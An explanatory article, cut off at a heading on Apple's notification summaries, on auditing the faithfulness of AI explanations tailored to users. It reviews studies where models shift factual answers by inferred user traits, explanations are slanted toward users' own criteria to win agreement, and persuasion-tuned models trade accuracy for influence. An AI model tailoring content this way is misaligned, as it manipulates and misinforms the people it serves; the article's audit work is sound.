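# Auditing the faithfulness of AI explanations tailored to each user

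## What a faithful tailored explanation is

Chatbots, search engines and news apps use large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely continuations, to explain documents to users. The explanation often depends on who is asking. A tailored explanation is a text that an AI system writes for one user and varies with the information the system has or infers about that user. Its source is the document or body of evidence it is supposed to convey.

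Each reader of a tailored explanation gets a different version and sees only that one. An auditor therefore has to collect many versions, whereas a printed medicine leaflet has a single text that anyone can check against the research. Some auditors collect what real users receive in their own accounts (a field audit), and others run accounts that pose as ordinary users (sock puppets). A third method is to send a model two requests that are identical except for one user attribute (a counterfactual pair). Auditors usually do this through an API, the programming interface for developers, which lacks most features of the consumer product. In all three methods, the profile is the traits or history that the system receives or infers.

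In an invented five-year drug trial, 4 in 100 people without the drug had a stroke, compared with 3 in 100 people who took it. The drug also made 10 in 100 people dizzy. Two people ask a chatbot about the trial. One learns that the drug cuts strokes by a quarter, while the other learns that for every 100 people who take it, it prevents one stroke and makes 10 people dizzy. Neither explanation contains a false number, but the two readers could easily make different decisions about taking the drug.

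### Why two people get different answers

Part of the difference between the explanations two users receive is due to chance. A language model picks each word or word fragment from a probability distribution, so the same user can ask the same question twice, under the same settings, and get two different answers. An auditor who ignores this repeat variation will attribute some chance differences to the users.

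*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both the effect of wording and how often conclusions differ when the same question is repeated. The researchers built 6,614 pairs of questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of clinical trials, and gave eight language models the same trial abstracts for both questions in a pair. One question was positive ("Does X work for Y?") and the other negative ("Does X not work for Y?"). An AI judge, meaning a language model that rates the output of another system, then labelled whether each answer concluded that the outcome was higher, lower, the same or uncertain. The labels matched in 72.0% of the oppositely worded pairs, compared with 76.2% when the same positive question was asked twice. So almost a quarter of pairs disagreed even when the questions were identical, and opposite wording added about four percentage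 points of disagreement.

The wording effect grew when the simulated patient kept pressing. In four-turn conversations, agreement fell from 78.4% at baseline to 70.7%. Plain and technical language gave similar results. Some of these disagreements are mild, since "lower" and "uncertain" count as disagreeing. Measures of surface similarity, such as shared citations and shared numbers, barely changed between the conditions, so an auditor who relied on them would have missed most of what the judge found.

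Yun and colleagues kept the documents fixed, but many chatbots search for pages and pass them to the model along with the question. As Yun and colleagues point out, a plain-language question may then retrieve different documents than a technical one would. The user's location can also affect which pages are retrieved. Users in Leeds and Chicago who ask about the stroke drug may get pages from regulators that have approved it for different uses. Each explanation may be faithful to its own sources, but an auditor who compares both with the trial report would mistake differences caused by the search for errors in the writing.

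Users also state preferences, such as short answers or simple words, and a system may act on unstated ones too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, classes some default behaviours as guidelines, which contextual cues or user history can override without an explicit request (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. That override is fairly harmless, but a user with a long history of wanting one-line answers might get one line about the trial, which could leave out the dizziness.

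Saved memory carries facts from old conversations into new ones, which can cause errors. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, formally define an error as personalisation-induced if the model's most probable answer to a question is correct without the user's information and incorrect with it. To test whether such errors reach the person asking, they simulated teaching, with small language models as learners and larger ones as teachers, on 100 questions that the learners could not answer unaided. Learners were 10.5% less accurate on average when their teachers had access to a user's history. The teachers were fairly small models from 2024 and the learners were not human, so the result is evidence that the mechanism exists but a poor guide to the size of the effect in current products. The definition also leaves out cases where memory corrects a wrong answer.

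Finally, a model can infer a user's traits from the way they write. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, placed each one before a new question with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, and compared the answers across groups of users. They called a model sensitive to a trait on a question if its answers differed significantly between groups, and biased if the answers differed in a consistent direction across all the questions on a subject. Llama 3 and Qwen3, the two models tested, were sensitive to ethnicity and gender on more than half the questions in some subjects. On politically charged factual questions, the answers leaned conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones.

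The shifts behind these percentages are smaller than the percentages suggest. For gender and ethnicity, the consistent shifts in the yes-or-no subjects are not much larger than 0.1 in log odds, which would move an even chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. The researchers also chose their medical and legal questions from those on which the model was least certain, where a small push changes the most answers. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, so some of the effect may come from what people had been talking about. The finding still holds, though, and no single user could notice a small shift in one direction repeated over millions of conversations.

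### Faithfulness, accuracy and slant

An explanation is faithful when it agrees with its source, including on what is important, and factually accurate when it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Researchers make the same distinction when they classify language models' errors, or "hallucinations". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the agency rejected the vaccine is unfaithful to the article.

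That summary is also false, but an explanation can be unfaithful without being inaccurate, or the reverse. Suppose a larger study later finds that the stroke drug does nothing. An explanation that gives the original trial's 4 and 3 in 100 would still be faithful to the trial, but it would be inaccurate about the drug. Or suppose the chatbot adds that the drug lowers blood pressure, which is true but which the trial never measured. That addition is accurate but unfaithful. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) traces many such conflicts to documents that contradict what the model learned in training. The distinction matters to auditors because they can check faithfulness by carefully comparing the explanation with its source, but to check accuracy they need someone who knows the truth about the drug.

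*Averaging Bias* (2026) tests faithfulness by giving an AI judge the source and one sentence of a summary. The judge is told to pass the sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Paraphrase is fine, and the judge must fail doubtful cases. This test catches fabrications and altered facts but not omissions, because the judge sees only sentences that are in the summary. The automatic scores in the next section have versions of the same problem.

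A definition of distortion must therefore cover more than false sentences. A distortion is a fabrication, alteration, omission or shift of emphasis that would leave the reader with a belief the source does not support. Distortion is systematic when, beyond what chance explains, it recurs in one direction or affects some users more than others. Slant is a lean towards one side that comes from selection or emphasis. It can occur without any false sentences, and it can be too slight in any one text to count as a distortion.

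Faithfulness to a source is easy to confuse with a second technical use of the word. Researchers who study how AI systems explain their own decisions call an explanation faithful when it matches how the system reached its output. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) gives the example of a service that suggests *The Bourne Identity* and explains that it is a spy film, like others the user enjoys. The service actually suggested it because people with similar tastes had liked it, so the explanation misdescribes the system even though every statement about the film is true. Detecting this kind of error requires looking inside the system, whereas an outsider can audit faithfulness to a source with only the source and the text.

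### One trial, four readers

A chatbot might explain the stroke trial to four different people as follows.

| Reader | Faithful version | Distorted version |
|---|---|---|
| Child whose grandfather takes the drug | "A stroke is when part of the brain stops getting blood. Out of 100 people without the medicine, 4 had a stroke in five years. Out of 100 people with it, 3 did. It made 10 of them dizzy." | "The medicine stops Grandpa from having a stroke." |
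| Doctor | "Five-year stroke risk 3% against 4%. Absolute reduction 1 percentage point, relative reduction 25%, number needed to treat 100. Drug-related dizziness 10%." | "Relative reduction in stroke 25%. Well tolerated." |
| Anxious patient | "Most people had no stroke either way: 96 in 100 without the drug and 97 in 100 with it, over five years. The drug made 10 in 100 dizzy. The other 90 had no dizziness from it." | "Most people had no stroke, and the drug improved their chances further. There is nothing to worry about." |
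| Enthusiast for new medicines | "The drug cut strokes by a quarter, from 4 in 100 to 3 in 100 over five years. The price was dizziness in 10 in 100." | "The drug cut strokes by a quarter." |

The faithful versions differ a great deal. The child gets a definition of stroke. The doctor gets the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take the drug for five years to prevent one stroke. The patient gets the same risks expressed as the number of people who stayed well, and the enthusiast gets the good news first. All of this is legitimate tailoring. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation as a goal-directed activity that takes place in a particular situation, and on that view a single text would serve most of these four readers badly. Three core facts stay fixed: the two stroke rates, the five years and the dizziness. Even these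 don't all matter equally to every reader. Leaving the five years out of the child's version would probably do no damage, but a patient who took the figures as yearly risks would be badly misled.

The child's distorted version turns a small reduction in risk into a certainty. The doctor's says "well tolerated" even though one patient in ten feels dizzy. The patient's leaves out the dizziness to spare her feelings, so she might first learn of it by getting dizzy on the stairs.

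The enthusiast's distorted version is the hardest to catch, because the trial supports every word of it. "A quarter fewer strokes" describes a fall from 4 to 3 in 100, but also a fall from 40 to 30 in 100 or from 4 to 3 in 10,000. The phrase leaves out the starting risk, so a reader who imagines a starting risk of 40 in 100 will believe that the drug prevents ten strokes per 100 people when it prevents one. A stroke specialist who already knows the starting risk can work out the right figure. Because the same phrase can inform one reader and mislead another, an auditor sometimes has to decide who the reader is before scoring a text. One solution is to fix a question that any reader should be able to answer afterwards: of 100 people who take the drug for five years, how many avoid a stroke because of it? Someone who knows only that there were "a quarter fewer strokes" cannot work out that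 the answer is one.

"One fewer in 100" can also mislead. If the drug removed a quarter of strokes at every level of risk, a patient whose own risk was 20 in 100 would see it fall by five points rather than one, and the relative figure would be more informative for her. The trial as described does not establish that the proportion holds for her, but an explanation that gives both figures lets her or her doctor ask whether it does.

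Leaving out the side effect is a plainer fault. The drug makes ten people dizzy for every stroke it prevents, and a reader who sees only the stroke figures learns of the benefit but not the harm. Every summary leaves things out, and Maes and colleagues, who use "faithful" in their own sense, also allow a faithful explanation to omit non-essential information. The child doesn't need the trial's confidence intervals, for example. But a side effect that affects one person in ten is among the trial's main findings, and there is no reason to leave it out for any of the four readers.

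Some traits should change the content as well as the style. If the patient has told the chatbot that she fell twice last winter, the explanation should put the dizziness first. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a trait as relevant if removing it from the question would change the information needed to answer. When they told Llama 3.3 that the user was, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or someone with a PhD, its accuracy on a set of factual questions differed by up to 3.8% between identities, though the correct answers were the same for everyone. Signals inside the model still separated true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity, so the identity affected which answer the model gave but left its knowledge intact.

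Their remedy has the model strip out irrelevant traits, write a neutral answer, adapt only its presentation to the user, and check that the meaning has survived. If it has not, the user gets the neutral answer. Stripping out the traits cut the differences between identities by 77% on average. This is a sensible account of what tailoring should leave unchanged, but it has one weakness as a standard of faithfulness. It compares the tailored answer with the model's own neutral answer, so if the neutral answer omits the dizziness, every user's answer omits it too and the check does not detect the omission.

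### Whether emphasis changes decisions

An explanation's emphasis matters mainly if readers respond to it. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested whether they do, with 167 participants and three prediction tasks: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone will want a second date.

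Participants first made decisions without help, and from these the researchers estimated which criteria each person relied on. In the main phase, participants made an initial decision, saw an AI prediction with an explanation that highlighted certain criteria, and then made a final decision. The prediction was always the AI's real one. Only the highlighted criteria changed, by a simple blend:

explanation = α × the user's criteria + (1 − α) × the AI's criteria

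At α = 0 the explanation reflected the AI's own criteria, and at α = 1 it reflected the user's. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five strengths and did not know about the adjustment.

In the income task, participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75. The same happened in the dating task, where agreement also rose at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly at any strength, but trust and satisfaction rose, most noticeably from 0.75. These thresholds are for statistical significance, so they don't show how much agreement rose. According to the abstract, alignment made participants "more uniformly susceptible", which suggests that differences between people protected them less as the explanations came closer to their own thinking.

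In the high-stakes setting, 71.8% of participants objected to the adjustment once the researchers revealed it, 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory.

The experiment concerns the second sense of faithfulness, since the altered explanations misdescribed the AI's reasons, but the mechanism carries over to the drug trial example. The advice stayed the same, the emphasis moved towards what the reader already cared about, and in two tasks out of three people followed the advice more often. An enthusiast who hears only about the quarter fewer strokes is in a similar position. In the reoffending task, satisfaction rose without any change in decisions. That should worry an auditor too, because user ratings, which companies have plenty of, could be higher for explanations that flatter.

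### Four quantities an audit can estimate

An audit needs a target quantity, the number it sets out to estimate, and four are useful. The overall distortion rate is the share of all explanations that contain a distortion. The gap between groups is the difference between their distortion rates. The rate in the worst-served group is the highest distortion rate of any group. To measure slant across the population, a rater compares each explanation with the trial and scores it from −1 (tilted against the drug) to +1 (tilted in its favour), and the auditor takes the mean.

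A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose three systems each explain the stroke trial to 1,000 people, 900 in a large group and 100 in a small one.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion rate, large group | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Distortion rate, small group | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Overall distortion rate | 3.8% | 10% | 0% |
| Gap between groups | 18 points | 0 points | 0 points |
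| Rate in worst-served group | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Slant across the population | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

System A distorts 38 explanations, 18 in the large group and 20 in the small one. Its maker could truthfully advertise a lower error rate than System B's, even though System A misinformed one in five people in the small group. System B has the same error rate in both groups but misleads more people overall. A small gap between the groups' error rates isn't worth much by itself, because System A's maker could close the gap without helping anyone by raising the large group's rate to 20%.

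System C has no distortions. Each of its explanations gives all three core facts, opening with the benefit and leaving the dizziness to a final clause. No individual reader ends up with an unsupported belief, but a thousand readers get a slight push in the same direction. This may hardly matter for one drug, but it might for a ballot measure.

An average slant can also hide differences between groups. If half the users received explanations at +0.2 and the other half at −0.2, the population average would be zero, even though the two halves would be reading accounts of the same drug slanted in opposite directions. The opposite political leans that Kearney and colleagues found for older and younger users could cancel in the same way, so an auditor has to compute slant within groups as well as across them.

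With more than two groups, an auditor also has to define the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues average how far each identity's score is from the mean of all identities, which dilutes a problem that affects only one group. If 17 of their 18 identities had the same accuracy and the eighteenth scored ten points lower, the measure would be about 1.05 points. Using the result for the worst-served group avoids this dilution but is more sensitive to chance. If 18 groups all had a true distortion rate of 10% and an auditor checked 100 explanations from each, the worst-looking group would typically show a rate of around 15%.

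## Scoring plain-language medical summaries against their sources

All four quantities depend on judging whether each explanation distorts its source. Researchers who study plain-language medical summaries have developed several ways to judge this. Most of these methods score one summary meant for everyone, so their results don't show how errors differ between users. An auditor of tailored explanations still has to apply some version of the same check to every text in the sample.

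### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose the abstract of the invented stroke trial reads as follows.

> We gave the drug or a placebo to 8,000 adults aged 60 to 80 for five years. Strokes occurred in 3% of the drug group and 4% of the placebo group. The drug caused dizziness in 10% of the people who took it. We excluded people with kidney disease.

A chatbot simplifies it.

> A stroke happens when part of the brain loses its blood supply. In a five-year trial, a new drug cut the risk of stroke from 4 in 100 to 2 in 100. It prevents strokes in adults of all ages.

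A checker first splits the summary into claims that can be right or wrong independently. The summary's second sentence contains three claims, and a single verdict on the whole sentence would hide that two of them are correct. For each claim, the checker finds the relevant passage in the abstract and decides whether it supports the claim. Finally, the checker lists the important facts in the abstract and looks for each one in the summary.

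| Claim or fact | Passage in the abstract | Result | Error type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke happens when part of the brain loses its blood supply | None | Not addressed | Insertion |
| The trial lasted five years | "for five years" | Supported | None |
| Without the drug, 4 in 100 had a stroke | "4% of the placebo group" | Supported | None |
| With the drug, 2 in 100 had a stroke | "3% of the drug group" | Contradicted | Substitution |
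| The drug prevents strokes in adults of all ages | "adults aged 60 to 80" | Too broad | Substitution |
| The drug made 10 in 100 dizzy | "dizziness in 10%" | Missing from the summary | Deletion |
| The trial excluded people with kidney disease | "excluded people with kidney disease" | Missing from the summary | Deletion |

The error types come from *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj et al., 2022). An insertion adds something the original lacks, a deletion removes something, and a substitution changes the meaning of something in the original. The scheme also grades severity, which is necessary because a definition of a stroke and an invented cure rate would both be insertions, though the invented rate is a much more serious error.

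Devaraj and colleagues applied the scheme to two standard collections of simplified sentences and to the output of simplification models, and found frequent errors in both. The models tended to delete information, probably because the texts they learned from also left information out, but they made more substitutions than those texts contained. Automatic measures of similarity in meaning tracked deletions but correlated poorly with insertions and substitutions. A substitution can change a fact while leaving almost the whole sentence intact, as when "3 in 100" becomes "2 in 100". The models are long obsolete, but a checker still has to look for deletions, insertions and substitutions.

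### Background that the source lacks

The definition of a stroke fails a strict comparison with the abstract, even though it is true and a child would need it. This happens often in plain-language writing. In *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators with biomedical training compare all 2,740 sentences from 200 plain-language summaries of Cochrane reviews with the scientific abstracts. The annotators classed 44% of the sentences as added explanation, such as definitions and background, and 66% of those had no matching passage in the abstract. A strict checker would therefore flag about 29% of all the sentences, even though the review teams wrote the summaries themselves.

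In an audit of tailored explanations, a source-only checker would inflate the error rate and also create a gap between groups. Children get more definitions than doctors do, so the checker would wrongly flag more errors in the children's versions because those definitions aren't in the source.

PlainQAFact, the scoring method that You and Guo built, tries to avoid this by consulting outside references. It works in five steps, here applied to the stroke definition:

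1. A small language model classifies the sentence as either a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. If the sentence is an explanation, a search program retrieves related passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference.
3. A second model picks out a key phrase, such as "blood supply", and a third writes a question to which that phrase is the answer: "What does part of the brain lose when a stroke happens?"
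4. A fourth model looks for the answer in the abstract. For an explanation, it also looks in the retrieved passages.
5. The program scores how close the two answers are in meaning.

The score for a whole summary is the average over its sentences:

score = (s × n_s + e × n_e) / (n_s + n_e)

Here s is the average score of the n_s simplified sentences, and e is the average score of the n_e explanatory ones. A summary with seven simplified sentences averaging 0.9 and three explanatory sentences averaging 0.6 would score 0.81. Because the score is an average, a summary with nine good sentences and one dangerous one can still score high.

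To test the method, You and Guo had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrite each of the 200 Cochrane summaries to make its sentences false. They did the same with 200 summaries from CELLS, a larger collection that biomedical researchers wrote about their own papers. Seven language models wrote the summaries in a third set, FareBio. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 50%. QAFactEval and QuestEval are older question-based methods that use only the source.

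| Method | Cochrane summaries | CELLS | AI-written summaries (FareBio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainQAFact | 96.4% | 93.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2% | 99.3% | 75.7% |
| QAFactEval | 96.4% | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| QuestEval | 70.1% | 66.4% | 86.4% |

PlainQAFact does no better than QAFactEval on the Cochrane summaries, even though it was designed around them. The outside references help mainly with explanatory sentences, as intended. On summaries made up only of such sentences, adding the references raised the figure from 72.7% to 81.0%. GPT-4o did best on the first two sets, but it had also written the false versions and may have detected patterns in its own writing. You and Guo acknowledge that these versions may contain detectable traces, so they repeated the CELLS test with medical terms swapped by a fixed procedure. PlainQAFact again beat the other automatic scores.

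The result most relevant to an audit, on AI-written summaries, is poor. The 99% confidence interval for PlainQAFact runs from 48.8% to 82.1%, so the method may have done no better than chance. You and Guo partly blame the data, which contain only 33 false summaries and some wrong labels, but they also found failures in the method itself. One summary cut a numerical range short, ending it at "0", and PlainQAFact missed the error because it often fails to pick out numbers as key phrases. It could miss "2 in 100" in the stroke summary for the same reason. Another summary correctly described a contraceptive patch as a small adhesive square, but the search retrieved a passage about wound dressings, so the program found "nonstick dressing" instead of the expected answer, "adhesive".

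Using outside references also changes what the check measures. If the chatbot adds that the stroke drug lowers blood pressure, a textbook may confirm the claim and the sentence will pass, even though a reader would probably take it for a finding of the trial. An auditor could accept outside support for general background but require support from the trial report for anything that sounds like a result.

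### When a system outscores expert writers

Human judges have given AI systems very high marks. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference in which teams simplified biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence. In 2023, science-writing experts judged three sentences from each of 40 abstracts without knowing which versions people had written. They rated each sentence −1, 0 or 1 for completeness and for faithfulness. The organisers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged completeness and faithfulness into an accuracy score.

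| | Completeness | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 98.72 | 96.58 | 97.65 | 91.51 |
| Average of four human versions | 96.16 | 96.26 | 96.21 | 93.56 |
| Most accurate human version | 99.15 | 99.15 | 99.15 | 89.62 |

The best system, which the organisers had built on a version of GPT-3.5, beat three of the four human versions on accuracy. Its lead over the human average is small, though, and almost all of it comes from completeness. It led by 0.3 points on faithfulness, but with about 120 sentences, moving one sentence one step on the three-point scale changes that score by about 0.4 points. A different group of experts had rated the same system's output earlier that year and given it an accuracy score of 94.87. Changing the raters therefore changed its score by 2.8 points, about twice its lead over the human writers.

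The 2024 competition, which had no human versions for comparison, shows why accuracy is a weak score by itself. The most accurate of the 19 submissions scored 97.72 for accuracy but only 48.81 for simplicity. A system that copied the abstract word for word would presumably have been even more accurate. The submission with the best overall score used GPT-4o and scored 92.32 for simplicity, 93.07 for accuracy and 81.18 for completeness.

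High averages can also hide rare but severe errors. The best system of 2023 once invented the rest of an abstract, including numerical results. Its prompt contained pairs of original and simplified sentences, and the model apparently continued the pattern by making up another pair. If that sentence had been in the sample of 120 and received the lowest rating, the faithfulness score would have dropped by less than one point.

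Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions broader than the research supported. "Adults of all ages" in the stroke summary is this kind of overgeneralisation. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

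These results are easier to reconcile than they look. The competition asked for a simplified version of each sentence, which leaves room for every age range and time limit. A summariser has to cut something, and qualifications are easy to cut. The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per summary. If each sentence had a 3% chance of containing an overgeneralisation, independently of the others, 26% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one. Two auditors could therefore report "97% of sentences correct" and "a quarter of summaries wrong" for the same texts.

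Peters and Chin-Yee tested models that were current in early 2025, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The percentages and the trend they found may not hold for the models of late 2026. Their counting method should still be useful for newer models, because it detects a specific error that a general accuracy rating can easily miss.

### A perfect score with a missing warning

Suppose the chatbot corrects its stroke figure and adds the right age range. If the checker accepts the definition of a stroke as background, all five claims now pass and the summary scores 100%, even though it still doesn't tell the reader that the drug makes one person in ten dizzy.

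Some published guidelines count a summary as faithful even if it omits important information. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had several AI judges debate whether a summary was consistent with its source, and gave them 13 rules. One rule tells the judges to aim for accuracy rather than comprehensiveness, and two others state that a summary can leave out "crucial" details and still be consistent. The researchers derived such rules partly from human judgements, by having AI judges assess summaries that people had already labelled and write down the rules they used. They kept the rules that led to the human label and reversed those that did not. One rule that led to the wrong label required a summary to include crucial information about the document's main topic, so the tolerance for omissions seems to come partly from the human labels.

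Koupaee and colleagues also wrote guidance for human annotators, who looked for sentences that were hard to evaluate. One example concerns a study in which older adults who drank two or three cups of coffee a day did 15% better on memory tests. The researchers warned that they had not established cause and effect. Koupaee and colleagues accept a summary that drops this warning and says research "suggests" coffee "may boost" short-term memory, reasoning that "suggests" conveys enough doubt. That is defensible, although "boost" still implies a cause. They do object when lost context changes the meaning of a sentence, as when a summary presents a hypothetical cyberattack as a real warning. But leaving out a side effect doesn't change the meaning of any sentence in the summary, so this exception would not catch the omission.

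The lenient rule is reasonable because no summary could be faithful if every omission counted as an error. The usual reply is that completeness needs its own score.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. Their instructions for judging faithfulness also allow a sentence to omit details, but the paper measures completeness separately. GPT-4o lists candidate key facts from the document, and three models vote on which to keep. Human annotators then check which of the remaining facts the summary contains, and the completeness score is the share it contains. Three commercial models from 2024 averaged 87% for faithfulness and 52% for completeness on English documents, and 84% and 40% on medical papers.

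A separate score therefore shows much that the faithfulness score misses. But the 40% is not a failure rate, because the prompt only asked the models to summarise the text, and a short summary of a long paper has to leave out most of it. The score also gives every fact the same weight. Suppose the key facts of the stroke trial are the age range, the duration, the two stroke rates, the dizziness and the exclusion of people with kidney disease. A summary that omits only the dizziness gets five out of six, the same as one that omits only the duration. Min and colleagues sort medical facts into research findings, experiments, descriptions of diseases, treatment and prevention. Harms have no category, so a side effect counts only if the models place it in one of the others.

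A better score would depend on the reader. An auditor could count a missing fact as an error if leaving it out would change what that reader does or leave them with a false belief. The auditor might then require different facts for different people.

| Fact | Child | Doctor | Patient aged 45 | Patient aged 70 with kidney disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke rates with and without the drug | Required | Required | Required | Required |
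| Dizziness in 10 in 100 | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Five-year duration | Optional | Required | Required | Required |
| Participants aged 60 to 80 | Optional | Required | Required | Optional |
| Exclusion of people with kidney disease | Optional | Required | Optional | Required |
| 8,000 participants | Optional | Required | Optional | Optional |

A summary fails if it lacks a required fact, however many optional ones it contains. The auditor has to settle the list of required facts before seeing any summaries, because it would otherwise be tempting to excuse whatever the system left out. The chatbot may not have a record of a patient's kidney disease, so the safest rule is to require the exclusion for anyone deciding whether to take the drug, even though this makes the text slightly longer for readers without the disease.

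### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short AI-written answers with links to web pages, above its ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They got an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited.

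The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% conflicted with a cited page, and the page text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. Xu and colleagues call this second problem "omission", meaning that the source lacks the claim. Their check cannot detect the reverse problem, a summary that leaves out the side effect. Some of the 7.0% may be correct claims whose supporting text the researchers' program failed to retrieve.

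If the claims cover all of the roughly 7,600 overviews, each overview contains about 13 claims on average, so the 11 per cent that lack support come to about 1.4 per overview. The quality of the cited pages was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims. Every search came from a fresh browser profile in Northern Virginia with no history, so the result is a useful baseline for untailored answers, but it cannot show whether some users get worse ones.

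Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found far more unsupported material in the same product. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with grading criteria written by physicians. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages advised.

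Much of the difference between 11% and 43% probably comes from how the studies were designed. Long health questions are harder than trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues also judged statements, while Xu and colleagues judged smaller claims. If a statement contains three claims and each has an 11% chance of lacking support, about 30% of statements will contain at least one unsupported claim. Neither percentage includes overviews without citations. Among the health questions, 17.6% of overviews on high-risk topics had no citations, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones, so this kind of check misses a larger share of the high-risk overviews.

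Both figures depend on the judge's accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open model for checking claims against documents, and compared it with human coders on 100 statements. They agreed on 81%, and Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.61. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support and HallOumi did not, so HallOumi's support rate on this sample was 13 points too low. The 56.7% is an estimate corrected for such errors. A 13-point bias would be larger than the entire 11% in the other audit, so the judge has to be more accurate when the distortion rate is lower.

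A judge that does well on one kind of text can also do badly on another. Min and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human ratings of faithfulness. On medical papers, MiniCheck, a specialised checking model, had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ratings, while FineSurE, a method that used GPT-4o, had 0.62. On meeting transcripts, FineSurE did better, with 0.70 compared with 0.41 for MiniCheck. Min and colleagues also found that language models were systematically biased when they scored their own summaries. A company that uses one model both to write explanations and to judge them therefore risks biased scores.

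Human ratings are also an unreliable standard. The three human annotators in that study had an agreement score of only 0.46 on the faithfulness of medical summaries, the lowest of the six subject areas, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their score was 0.77 on whether a medical summary contained a listed key fact. Checking for a particular fact is apparently easier than judging whether a sentence is faithful, which is another reason to decide in advance what each reader needs to know.

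The physicians' criteria in HealthBench work in much the same way. Each question has its own list of criteria, with more points for the content that matters most and negative points for harmful claims. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, grade the overviews against these lists. They had also tested GPT-4.1 on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.707 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another (0.681).

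The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. The completeness score is somewhat unfair to Google, because the physicians wrote their criteria for a chatbot's replies, while an overview averages 283 words and has to answer in a single response. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the overview, so a company that fixed all its citations would not necessarily give better medical advice.

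### True claims that persuade

A political conversation may have no single source to check claims against, so researchers check them against facts about the world. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models tried to persuade people in conversation on 707 political issues. The researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

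Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different prompts up to 27%. Both methods worked by getting the model to supply more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also lowered accuracy. Tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect than either. An auditor who looks only for differences between users could therefore miss the larger effects of training or instructions that push everyone in the same direction.

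Chatbots do not seem to need inaccurate claims to persuade people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested one newer chatbot and reports that 95.7% of its claims passed the threshold for accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the earlier experiments. Inaccurate claims were not the main reason it persuaded people. This is a single model, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that checking facts can miss slant. A chatbot could give a voter ten true arguments for a ballot measure and none against it, and every claim would pass. To notice the imbalance, a checker would need a list of the important facts on both sides, like the list that includes the dizziness.

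## The audit of Apple's notification summaries

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs, shortens messages, emails and app alerts to a line or so. When it summarizes a private message, outsiders can see neither the message nor the summary. The feature was on by default when it reached most countries in December 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. As a result, many people read summaries they had not asked for.

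A language model with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) writes the summaries on the user's device. This protects privacy, but it also means there is no central public record of the summaries. Apple can't see much either, and heise online's *Faulty Apple Intelligence* explains that the company's privacy promises make it hard for Apple to improve its AI features.

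### A false headline under the BBC's name

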